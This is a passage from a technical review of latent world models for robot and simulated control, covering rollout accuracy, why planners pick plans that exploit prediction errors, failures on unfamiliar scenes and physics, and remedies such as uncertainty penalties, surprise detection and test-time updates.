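A collapsed encoder meets the first condition but not the second. The spiral encoder from the previous section meets both when combined with the right predictor. Faithfulness is therefore a weaker requirement than linear identifiability, because any reversible code can satisfy it, however nonlinear.

Their measure of the first condition is latent rollout consistency (LRC):

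$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2\bigl(z_H,\ \hat z_H\bigr)$$

Here $\hat z_H$ is the result of $H$ chained predictions from the start of an episode, using the recorded actions, and $z_H$ is the encoding of what the agent observed. A score of 100% means a perfect rollout, and 0% means one no better than always guessing the average latent state. A collapsed model can score well, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained probes to recover the true positions and velocities.

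The experiments used three simple simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it by turning the pole directly. In CartPole, it does the same by moving the cart the pole hangs from. In Reacher, it brings the tip of an arm to a target. DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel were each trained on every task twice, once from camera images and once from the simulator's true variables, called the oracle state. The test data were 1,000 episodes of random movement per task.

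With image inputs, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even where their rollouts were poor. Averaged over the models, image-based rollouts deteriorated until they were little more accurate than assuming that nothing moves. LeWorldModel has no policy or value function to fall back on, and its image-based version did not solve the tasks.

Random movement might be an unfair test for an agent that spends its time balancing a pole, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the measurement on episodes that each model's own controller produced. LRC was the same or lower in every case except LeWorldModel on Reacher from images.

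The paper's abstract states that none of the models solves its task by "actually faithfully modeling the dynamics of the environment". That fits the results for the image-based models. With the oracle state on CartPole, however, LeWorldModel had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps and earned a reward of 757 out of about 1,000. This result comes close to a counterexample.

### How an agent succeeds with poor predictions

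TD-MPC2's controller plans only three steps ahead and uses a value function to estimate the return after that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward, value and policy networks to see how much the predictor contributes. They then planned by MPC with the frozen encoder and predictor, using a probe to measure how far each predicted state was from the goal.

The version trained on the oracle state still earned about 900 on Pendulum and CartPole if it planned at least 20 to 50 steps ahead. The version trained on images never earned more than about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, both versions did well even when they planned only one step ahead.

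So the value function had been making up for inaccurate long-range predictions. This is a good way to solve one task, and TD-MPC2's predictor was not designed to produce accurate 30-step rollouts. But the value function estimates the rewards of the tasks it was trained on, so the agent's success is weak evidence that the same predictor could be used to plan for a new goal.

The result extends beyond three toy tasks. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested a published 317-million-parameter version of TD-MPC2, trained from oracle states on 30 tasks. Across those tasks, reward and 30-step LRC had a rank correlation of −0.11. With only 30 tasks, the true correlation could lie between about −0.46 and 0.27, which still rules out a strong positive link. On several walking tasks, the agent earned almost the highest possible reward with an LRC near zero.

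### Missing velocities and scrambled states

Probes recovered positions well from most of the models but velocities less well, especially from models trained on images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore gave image-based CartPole models the true velocities as an extra input. In testing, the models received these only at the start of each rollout. The table shows LRC after 10 steps, with the velocity error in brackets. An error of 100% equals that of a control probe trained on shuffled answers.

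| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle state | 95.2% (2.3%) | 97.4% (1.2%) | 100.0% (0.7%) |
| Images | 63.8% (9.5%) | 29.6% (11.5%) | 96.7% (10.2%) |
| Images and true velocities | 37.9% (8.1%) | 80.8% (1.9%) | 99.6% (1.3%) |
| One image | not tested | 27.7% (130.6%) | 79.4% (130.4%) |
| One image and true velocities | not tested | 79.5% (1.8%) | 99.3% (1.3%) |

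Adding the true velocities greatly improved TD-MPC2's short rollouts, but after 30 steps the LRC of the single-image version had fallen to 5.0%. That version still earned a reward of 865. DreamerV3 got worse with the velocities, possibly because its observation encoder received them but its prediction network did not.

LeWorldModel, by contrast, predicted accurately but planned poorly. When given one image and the true velocities, it still had an LRC of 94.4% after 30 steps but earned only 195. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider explain that swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, so accuracy over that horizon is not enough to plan the whole movement.

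Another experiment replaced the camera with a reversible scrambling of CartPole's five state variables. LeWorldModel solved the task with the plain variables and with one layer of scrambling, but failed with two. The scrambling loses no information, so missing information cannot explain the failure. Training again fell short of the best possible encoder.

A low LRC score doesn't always mean that a model is useless for control. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the true simulator and added noise only to the encoder, LRC could fall sharply while the reward stayed high. They describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model. They tested three model families in simple, deterministic environments, and do not claim that every latent world model fails in this way.

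### Training on longer rollouts

The same laboratory published a constructive reply in October 2026. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, train a predictor that outputs the rate at which the latent state changes:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = z_t + \Delta t\, f(z_t, a_t)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step and $f$ is the network. For control, they train it on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps and compare every predicted state with the encoding of what really happened, so errors that build up over a rollout add to the loss. To prevent collapse they use either SIGReg or a contrastive penalty, which pushes the latent states of different observations apart.

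With SIGReg, lengthening the training rollouts from one step to 20 raised the LRC one second ahead from 59% to 90% on Pendulum, from 62% to 99% on Reacher and from 0% to 86% on CartPole. An ordinary predictor trained on 20-step rollouts also averaged 90% to 95% at its best settings, so the rate-of-change design probably accounts for less of the improvement than the longer rollouts do. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) also slows the growth of error, by predicting each future latent state directly from the current one and the actions in between instead of chaining predictions.

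World2vec has about 263,000 parameters, compared with 5 million for TD-MPC2, 17 million for DreamerV3 and 18 million for LeWorldModel. These are the results from images, with LRC averaged over the three tasks:

| Model | LRC after one second | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
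| World2vec with SIGReg | 96.1% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| World2vec, contrastive | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 were trained by attempting the tasks and receiving rewards, whereas World2vec learned only from recordings of random movement. Its Pendulum and Reacher results are therefore good evidence that an agent can plan using learned dynamics alone. Schmidt and colleagues also specify goals with a short sequence of frames, so a goal can require the pole to be both upright and at rest.

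No model trained without rewards has solved CartPole from images. LRC is a poor indicator of this failure, since the contrastive version still scores 97.7% on CartPole. Schmidt and colleagues also measured how often the predicted latent state was closer to the real future than to any of 512 other observations, which happened only 39% of the time on CartPole. The SIGReg version has a more basic problem. It predicts its own latent states well, but they leave out much of the true CartPole state, which probes recovered with an $R^2$ of only about 0.39. It therefore fails the second condition for faithfulness.

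In a separate test without actions or images, Schmidt and colleagues applied the method to 71 chaotic systems whose variables they had scrambled into 50 numbers. They replaced the predictor network with a weighted sum of simple polynomial terms, which can be read as an equation, and this sum did about as well as a neural network. The typical $R^2$ for recovering the true variables by a linear fit was about 0.7 with no noise in the system and about 0.97 with the most noise, consistent with the theorems' requirement of variation in every direction. They gave the method the highest power in each system's equations, which nobody would know in advance for a new system.

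### Accurate predictions that lead to bad plans

Schmidt and colleagues also trained LeWorldModel on their own Reacher recordings. Its LRC was 95.2% after one second, but it reached only 14.7% of goals 25 steps away. Another copy, trained on the data released with LeWorldModel, had an LRC of 0.0% on the same test recordings but reached 81.6% of goals under the original procedure.

They suspect that the first copy predicts well only for the kind of random movement in its recordings. The cross-entropy method tries action sequences that lead to rarer states, where the predictor may be wrong. The search compounds this problem by keeping the sequences that score best, including any that score well only because of a prediction error.

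Better predictions would not help if the cost itself favours the wrong plan. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, define alignment as agreement about order: whenever one plan ends closer to the goal than another in the latent space, it should also end closer in reality. Let $c$ be a plan's true final distance from the goal. Suppose the encoder multiplies true distances by a factor between $m$ and $M$, and the predicted final state is wrong by at most $\epsilon$. The latent distance then satisfies

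$$m\,c - \epsilon \ \le\ c_{\text{latent}} \ \le\ M\,c + \epsilon$$

A better plan $i$ is certain to rank ahead of a worse plan $j$ only if $m\,c_j > M\,c_i + 2\epsilon$.

The earlier puck code $(p, 0.01v)$ has $m = 0.01$ and $M = 1$. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the goal is for the puck to rest at position 1. One plan leaves the puck at rest at 0.9, so its true distance from the goal is 0.1. Another sends the puck through position 1 at speed 1, so its true distance is 1. The latent distances are 0.1 and 0.01, so the planner chooses the second plan, which is ten times worse. With this code, the planner is guaranteed to rank two plans correctly only when one is more than a hundred times better than the other.

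To measure alignment, Wang and colleagues ran 64 random action sequences through both the world model and the simulator and compared the two rankings. They then tried adding extra losses to LeWorldModel during training. One is an action-inference loss like AVL-JEPA's. Another trains a network to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current state and the goal. The planner uses neither of the extra networks. These are the results on Push-T after one pass through the training data:

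| Training | Rank correlation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel without SIGReg | 0.031 | 2.0% |
| LeWorldModel | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| With the action-inference loss | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| With both extra losses | 0.412 | 92.7% |

Among the versions with SIGReg, the success rate nearly doubled while linear probe scores for the state and the actions differed by at most 0.03 in $R^2$. This strongly supports the claim that storing the right information is not enough for planning.

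The rank correlation explains only part of the improvement. Adding the second loss raised success from 64.0% to 92.7% without raising the correlation. For every version, the correlation was close to zero among the best plans at the end of the search, where the planner makes its final choice. The large gap also reflects faster learning. After ten passes, the version with both losses succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once, so luck in training could account for some of the differences.

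Distance also becomes less informative when the goal is far away. Zhao and colleagues point out that in a latent space with many dimensions, unrelated states tend to be about equally far apart. If latent states followed the 192-dimensional isotropic Gaussian distribution that SIGReg aims for, two random states would be 19.6 apart on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. A planner would then have little basis for choosing among several distant states. Zhao and colleagues add a second latent space, with its own encoder and predictor, for planning coarse routes. With goals 100 steps away, their method succeeded in 69.5% of attempts across five tasks, compared with 38.6% for LeWorldModel. On three of those tasks, the strongest competitor was an external controller based on Gemini.

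*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) proposes keeping the encoder but measuring distance along a network of links between neighbouring latent states, instead of in a straight line. Two points on either side of a wall are close in a straight line but far apart for an agent that has to use the door. The method was almost perfect at moving between two rooms and on Reacher, but fell short on tasks that involve pushing or lifting objects, even with a perfect predictor. One reason is that it treats each link as equally easy to follow in both directions, whereas knocking a cup over is much easier than standing it up again.

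### Whether actions leave a recognisable trace

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*ATM*, 2026) looked for a better guide to planning success than prediction loss. They trained a small network to infer each action from the encodings of the real images before and after it. If the network's error is low, different actions have distinguishable effects in the latent space. Among models trained for Cube, a simulated robot-arm task, low error on this test had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for low prediction loss.

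A predictor receives the action as an input, so its output could encode the action in a way that real observations never do. Suppose the puck's latent state has a spare third number that is zero for every real photograph, and the predictor sets it to a small multiple of the push. A network trained on predicted states would then infer every push perfectly from those states but fail completely on real ones. Chen and colleagues check for this by training one inference network on real changes and another on predicted changes, then testing both on each kind. ATM is named after the matrix of the four resulting errors.

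Training LeWorldModel to make actions easy to infer from changes in real encodings raised success on Cube from 74% to 84%. Training it to make actions easy to infer from predicted changes raised success only to 78%, although actions became much easier to infer from the model's predictions. On the two easier tasks, using predicted changes worked as well as using real ones or slightly better. The evidence that actions should be easy to infer from real encodings is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that a mismatch between real and predicted changes is harmful comes mainly from one task. Adding the mismatch to the paper's score raised its correlation with success only from 0.813 to 0.824.

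The test is a quick way to choose between models, taking three to five seconds per model once the latent states are stored. When two Cube models differed by more than five percentage points in success, the more successful one had the better combined score 98.8% of the time.

### Goals beyond the end of the rollout

Planning can fail even when the predictions and the measurement of distance are exact. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) asked how far away a target can be before a model stops giving useful guidance. They trained predictors on five frozen image and video encoders and tested them on simulated robot tasks such as opening doors and drawers. At points along an expert's demonstration, the model scored the expert's next five actions and 100 random sequences. They counted a target as within range if, on average, no more than 10% of the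 random sequences scored better than the expert's.

With five-step rollouts, the range was five to ten steps, while the tasks took the expert 16 to 53. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend the range. Alrasheed and colleagues also replaced the predictor with the simulator itself and measured true distances. The success rate still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to 20. With the learned model, it was 40% at 20 steps, so prediction error explained almost none of the drop.

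A five-step rollout can't reach a distant target, so the planner picks the actions that get closest within those steps. This works only if every good action brings the robot nearer to the target, but a robot often has to move its gripper into position first, which may increase the distance. In the drawer-closing task, with a target 20 steps away, about 75 of the 100 random sequences scored better than the expert's. When the rollout was also 20 steps long, none did.

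Longer rollouts helped in full trials as well, where the model had to complete 16 tasks from an image of the finished result:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollouts, no new observations | 23% |
| Five-step rollouts, replanning at every step | 30% |
| 30-step rollouts, replanning, same computation | 47% |
| 30-step rollouts, replanning, six times the computation | 52% |
| Five-step rollouts with intermediate goals | 76% |

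The intermediate goals in the last row came from an expert's demonstration of the same episode, much as a person supplied them to V-JEPA 2-AC, so a robot couldn't use this method by itself. The predictor still mattered, since an untrained predictor with the same goals succeeded in 0.8% of attempts in an earlier comparison.

Accuracy matters more again once the rollout is long enough. On eight tasks with targets 20 steps away, lengthening the rollout from five steps to 20 without extra computation raised success from 17% to 29% with the learned predictor, and from 4% to 46% with the simulator. The two planners measured distance differently, so prediction error may not account for the whole gap.

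A policy can also reduce the search needed. Alrasheed and colleagues had π0, a policy that maps images and written instructions to actions, propose eight action sequences at each step. The world model chose the one it predicted would come closest to an intermediate goal. Success rose from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, both methods stayed near zero because the world model had no good proposals to choose from.

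### Learning to predict and to act together

LeWAM builds the policy into the world model. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, train an encoder, a predictor and a policy at the same time, with about 17 million parameters in all:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The action loss trains the policy to reproduce recorded actions, given the recent past and the goal. It does this by flow matching, which turns random noise into a sequence of actions in small steps, so the policy can propose several different ways of reaching the goal. A network that outputs a single average answer might steer between two doors and into the wall. Both the prediction loss and the action loss shape the encoder. (*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a different model that is also called LeWAM.)

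To plan, LeWAM samples action sequences from the policy and rolls each out with the predictor. It then adjusts the actions by gradient descent to bring the final latent state closer to the goal, and replans as in ordinary MPC. The search therefore starts from plausible actions instead of the random ones that LeWorldModel uses.

LeWAM achieved an average success rate of 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact between objects, compared with 28.6% for LeWorldModel. With goals 100 steps away, LeWAM averaged 46.2% across four tasks, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel. It also planned 32 times faster. On Push-T, probes recovered the objects' state slightly better from LeWorldModel ($R^2$ = 0.95) than from LeWAM ($R^2$ = 0.90), so LeWAM's advantage does not come from encoding more information about the objects.

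Much of LeWAM's success comes from its policy. Without planning, the policy succeeded in 86.7% of attempts on average across four tasks. On Push-T, planning added 14.7 percentage points, but only 2.7 when Fu and colleagues trained the model without SIGReg. LeWAM's high success rate is therefore no better evidence of accurate dynamics than TD-MPC2's. Fu and colleagues also tested the predictor more fairly, by removing the policy and planning with the cross-entropy method. The results were competitive with LeWorldModel's on Push-T and better on Cube, so learning to act did not harm the predictor and may have improved it.

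The policy imitates recordings that include expert demonstrations. Fu and colleagues trained or adapted a separate model for each task. They ran only the policy on a real robot arm, so whether LeWAM's planning helps on a physical robot is still untested. The policy succeeded in 33% of trials, compared with 39% for the established imitation method Diffusion Policy and 29% for π0.5.

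## What happens outside the training data

A plan for the puck can fail on an unfamiliar line for three reasons. The encoder may give the image the wrong latent state. For example, if every puck in the recordings was grey, it may encode a line with a red puck as an empty line. The line may also have physics that the predictor never learned, such as friction. Or the planner may choose a sequence of pushes unlike any in the recordings because the predictor wrongly forecasts a perfect result. This last failure can happen even when nothing in the world has changed, because the search itself takes the model outside its training data.

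### Unfamiliar images

Maes and colleagues used their test platform to compare five systems on Push-T and Cube, including two not yet described in this report. PLDM is a JEPA much like LeWorldModel, but with several extra losses in place of LeWorldModel's single Gaussian penalty. GCBC has no world model and learns to copy an expert's actions. For Push-T, all five systems learned from the same expert recordings.

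| System | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | 78% | 62% |
| GCBC | 75% | 84% |
| TD-MPC2 | 12% | 4% |

Maes and colleagues then changed one property of the Push-T scene at a time, without retraining the models. These are some of the success rates:

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Canvas colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
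| Agent's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Agent's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Agent's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

LeWorldModel starts from 94% in one table and 50.8% in the other because the tasks come from different recordings. According to the paper's appendix, each task takes its start and goal from a single recording, 25 steps apart, and gives the agent 50 steps to get from one to the other. The first table uses recordings of an expert, and the second uses recordings of random movement. LeWorldModel scored 43 points lower on the second set of tasks, and DINO-WM 72 points lower, even though the scene's appearance and physics were unchanged, because the starts and goals were unlike those in the training data.

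Changing the agent's colour makes almost no difference to DINO-WM's success rate, which is 18% with the new colour and 20% in the matching baseline. In an earlier version of the study, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared the same scores for altered scenes with a baseline of 94%, so the new colour appeared to cut success from 94% to 18%.

Changing the canvas colour cut LeWorldModel's success rate from 50.8% to 6%, a drop too large to be explained by chance. The scores for altered scenes are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 attempts each, and 3 successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 17%. Canvas colour doesn't affect how the block moves, so the drop must begin with the encoder. LeWorldModel still did well on backgrounds close to the original white, and fairly well on green ones, but it mostly failed on red, blue and purple. Maes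 and colleagues suspect that it relies on particular colour contrasts rather than the geometry of the task. By contrast, PLDM's 52% with a new agent shape is no different from its baseline.

Decoding the latent state can show how an encoder represents an unfamiliar scene. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a model whose reconstruction of a new maze has the agent and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from its training data. A planner using that latent state would plan around the training maze's walls and steer the agent into the real ones.

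### Why prediction error was a poor warning

Maes and colleagues also tested whether prediction error was linked to planning failure. They ran 256 Push-T tasks in each of four settings: the expert's training recordings, other expert recordings, random movement, and random movement with every property of the scene changed. The average error rose from one setting to the next. Within each setting, though, successful and failed plans had similar ranges of error, for both LeWorldModel and PLDM. Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, cause most planning failures.

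The result does not fully support that conclusion, because the same problem that makes a plan fail can also make the prediction error low. An encoder that fails to represent a red puck will encode the line as empty both before and after the push. The predictor can forecast this perfectly, so the error is zero even though the plan fails. A failed plan may also be easy to predict because a pusher that misses the block leaves it where it was.

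A more direct test is to correct the predictions and see whether planning improves. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 300 candidate plans from the same starting point in a simulator and ranked them by latent distance to the goal. On Push-T, the rank correlation with the true distances was 0.193 when they used LeWorldModel's predicted outcomes and 0.631 when they used encodings of the real outcomes. On Reacher, the same change raised the correlation from 0.464 to 0.975. So bad predictions worsen LeWorldModel's choice of plan, even in ordinary scenes. On Cube, neither ranking was informative, so the measure of distance was at fault there.

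Min and colleagues also explain how total error can hide this. They split the error into a part shared by all 300 plans and a part that differs between plans. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the part that differs ranked the plans better than correcting only the shared part, although it left more total error. The overlap that Maes and colleagues found is therefore good evidence against using total prediction error as a warning sign, but weak evidence that prediction errors are harmless.

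### Unfamiliar physics

None of the changes in the Push-T table alters friction or mass. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes in a maze where the agent moves a point by applying forces. The unmodified model reached 84% of its goals under the original physics, 82% with the mass cut to a fifth, and 76% with the damping multiplied by 20.

These losses are small for such large changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the predictor can infer the new physics from the last three images. Replanning helps too, as it did for the puck that met friction. But mistakes are easier to correct in a maze, where a point that moves too far can usually turn back, than on a table, where an arm that pushes a cup too far may push it off the edge.

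### Plans that look better than they are

Suppose the planner compares 300 plans whose true costs follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictor's errors in cost also follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best plan typically has a true cost of about 7.1. The plan with the lowest predicted cost typically has a prediction of about 5.9 and a true cost of about 8.0. This prediction is about 2 too low because the search selects plans for low predicted cost, whether that comes from a good plan or a lucky error.

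So far the planner has still gained, since 8.0 is better than the average plan's 10. It can lose that gain when a few unfamiliar plans have much larger errors than the rest. Suppose the predictor is exactly right about 290 of the plans. The other ten are unusual, each has a true cost of 10, and the errors in their predicted costs have a standard deviation of 5. In about 96% of batches, at least one of these ten will have a lower predicted cost than the best of the 290, and the planner will choose one of them. It then gets only an average plan, even though the prediction error over the whole batch is only about 0.13 per plan.

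Further rounds of search make this worse because they keep returning to action sequences that the model's error makes look better than they are (*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, 2026).

What matters is therefore the largest error among the plans that the planner considers. Let $c$ be a plan's true cost and $\hat c$ its predicted cost, and suppose that no prediction is wrong by more than $\Delta$. The chosen plan has the lowest predicted cost, so

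$$c_{\text{chosen}} \le \hat c_{\text{chosen}} + \Delta \le \hat c_{\text{best}} + \Delta \le c_{\text{best}} + 2\Delta$$

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a result of this kind for latent planning. A low average error on the training data gives no information about $\Delta$.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect by executing the planner's current plan after every round of its search. Their clearest case is DINO-WM on Wall, a task where the agent must go through a door into another room. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept improving. By round 30, the planner no longer solved 52% of the problems it had solved at some point in the search.

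The effect varied widely across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. Seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. On Push-T, DINO-WM lost none. The Wall result arose because the plans exploit position labels in the released training data that disagree with the images. After retraining on corrected labels, the model reached 82%.

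Two other studies found little sign of the problem becoming severe. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on a task in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, perhaps because the rollouts were short and the agent replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that every planner tested was too optimistic, but by nearly the same amount. There was no evidence that a planner that follows the model's gradients finds more errors than one that samples at random, though one might expect it to.

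TD-MPC2's 12% on Push-T may be an example of exploitation by a learned policy. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose unfamiliar actions for which the predictor gave misleading results, and a plot of its latent states shows them quickly leaving the region covered by the expert recordings. The same code did well on other tasks when the agent could practise in the environment. When an agent practises, actions that looked promising but failed become training data, a correction that fixed recordings don't provide.

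### Making the planner more cautious

A simple precaution is to allow only actions within the range of the training data. On Wall, this reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On Cube, it did not change the share, because 97% of the actions were already within range. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model mispredicted.

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn from fixed recordings, faced this problem before latent world models became popular. Their usual answer was to penalise plans about which the model is uncertain:

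$$C = \hat c + \kappa\,u$$

Here $u$ measures the uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. A common way to estimate $u$ is to train several predictors from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of training data and to differ elsewhere. In the example with ten unusual plans, let $u$ be 5 for those ten and zero for the rest, with $\kappa = 2$. The chance that the planner picks one of the ten then falls from 96% to about 5%.

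That calculation assumes $u$ is correct. Predictors trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, and wrong position labels would cause errors in all of them. The penalty also applies to every unfamiliar plan, including good ones. If the recordings contain only gentle pushes and a distant goal requires a hard push, a cautious planner may never choose it.

Tian and colleagues use a more specific penalty, based on an action-inference network that they train like AVL-JEPA's. The network infers actions from the states that the world model predicts for a plan, and the plan is penalised if these don't match the planned actions. The world models in their tests make one prediction for every five actions, and different sets of five can lead to the same state, so the network estimates only the sum of the five.

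This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model, and added at most 3.1% to planning time in any test. With replanning, LeWorldModel's success on Cube rose from 70% to 81%. However, the method compares the plan with the model's own forecast, not with what actually happens. If the predictor has learned $v' = v + a$ and the line now has friction, the difference between successive predicted velocities still exactly equals the planned push, so the penalty is zero even though the puck stops short.

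### Detecting trouble before acting

Hansen and Wang argue that a model's failures are predictable because they are concentrated where training data is scarce. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks. It has a decoder, and it generates each forecast by gradually removing random noise. They tested three warning signs:

- They decode the predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again, and measure how far the result has moved.
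- They measure how much the forecast keeps changing during the last steps of noise removal.
- They repeat the forecast with different random noise and measure how much the results disagree.

Fast-moving scenes raise all of these measures, so each is divided by the usual amount of change in the scene. On about 9,000 unseen recordings, each measure had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the rollout. Tian and colleagues got much weaker results when they used novelty scores to separate failing plans from successful ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.63.

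The two studies used different models and signals, but there is also a more general reason to expect this gap. Hansen and Wang scored recorded sequences of actions, which nobody had chosen for their predicted results. Tian and colleagues scored plans that a search had already selected because they appeared to reach the goal, so the predicted end of a bad plan looked like an ordinary scene. This is also a problem for *MEND* (2026), which flags suspicious parts of a predicted latent state and moves them towards realistic values, because a realistic prediction can still be wrong.

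Bad images are easier to detect, because the agent has the image before it acts. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, do this with DreamerV3, which assigns probabilities to latent states. Their measure of surprise is

$$\text{surprise} = \mathrm{KL}\bigl[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\ \|\ p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\bigr]$$

where $h_t$ summarises the past, $p$ is the model's forecast before it receives the image $x_t$, and $q$ is its estimate afterwards. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. If an agent has several sensors, the method looks for the combination with the least surprise and ignores the rest. If it has only one, the method rejects any image that the model reconstructs unusually badly, with an error five standard deviations above normal. The agent then acts on its own forecast until a usable image arrives.

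In driving simulations with glare, noise and blocked views, agents with this method lost less performance than the alternatives as sensors failed. In the tests with several sensors, at least one always worked. An agent with a single sensor has no other to rely on, so its forecasts gradually drift from reality while it ignores the camera. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest pairing the method with a cautious response such as pulling over.

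An agent can't tell from surprise alone whether its sensor or its forecast is wrong. When it forecasts the puck at 1 and the camera shows it at 0.9, it should trust the forecast if glare has shifted the puck's apparent position, but trust the camera if friction has stopped the puck. A method that favours the least surprising sensors could discard the only one that shows where the puck really stopped.

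An agent can therefore often detect a corrupted or strange image before it acts, but detection only gives it a reason to use another sensor, slow down or stop. It is much less likely to recognise a plan that exploits the model's errors. The action-matching penalty helps with such plans because it changes the ranking, so the planner chooses a different plan. It does not need to identify bad plans reliably to do this. No calculation the agent can make before the first push will reveal friction on a line that looks like every other line.

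### Learning from the first mistakes

AdaJEPA corrects the model using the results of the agent's actions. After each short sequence of actions, it compares the prediction with the encoding of what happened, makes one small update to the last layers of the encoder and predictor, and plans again. It uses only the five most recent results and restores the original weights before the next episode. An update adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

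The gains depend on what has changed. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, success rose from 49% to 55%, and to 71% when Wang and colleagues updated the predictor's first layer instead of its last. With blocks of unfamiliar shapes, success nearly doubled. With altered mass or damping, it rose by at most 5 percentage points under the same planner and the default update, which could be due to chance. The method helped little when the block or the target was changed to red. Wang and colleagues think the model used colour to distinguish the block from the target. If so, the encoder's representation of what happened is also unreliable, and the update has no correct target to learn from.

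Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, studied what the updates change. They stopped the simulator during tasks, tried nine different actions from the same state, and separated the error that all nine predictions shared from the error that depended on the action. With an unfamiliar block, AdaJEPA cut the shared error by 54% and the action-dependent error by only 7%, both measured as squared distances.

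A shared error $b$ matters because it shifts the target. If the true outcome is $z$ and the prediction is $z + b$, then

$$\lVert (z + b) - z_g \rVert = \lVert z - (z_g - b) \rVert$$

so the planner in effect aims for $z_g - b$. If friction makes every prediction for the puck 0.1 too far to the right, a plan to reach position 1 will stop at 0.9. Subtracting 0.1 from every prediction fixes this without any new knowledge of how pushes work. When Niu and colleagues added only AdaJEPA's shared correction to the original model, they recovered 91% of its improvement. AdaJEPA is therefore mostly recalibrating the model, and its success is not evidence that the model has learned the new dynamics.

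Such a correction soon goes out of date. When Niu and colleagues reused one from the previous episode, the success rate was 26 percentage points lower than with a fresh correction, and lower than with no correction. Their method keeps a quick correction that resets after each episode and adds a slower one that learns from many episodes. After 100 episodes with the unfamiliar block, it succeeded in 77% of attempts, compared with 52% for AdaJEPA and 25% for the original model. Both methods can learn only after the agent acts, so neither can prevent an irreversible first mistake.

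### Broader training data

The other approach is to make fewer situations unfamiliar to the model. Hansen and Wang's recordings covered the tasks unevenly, with 20 of the 200 tasks supplying 26% of the images. When they continued training and gave every task equal weight, rollouts became more accurate and responded more to the agent's actions.

They also collected new recordings for ten tasks the model had never seen, 50 per task from each source. One source was a "curious" agent that chose the actions for which the first warning sign was strongest. The table compares image accuracy, measured against repeating the last frame, with the planning score. Random actions without planning scored 0.118.

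| New recordings | Accuracy against repeating the last frame | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curious agent | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All sources together | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

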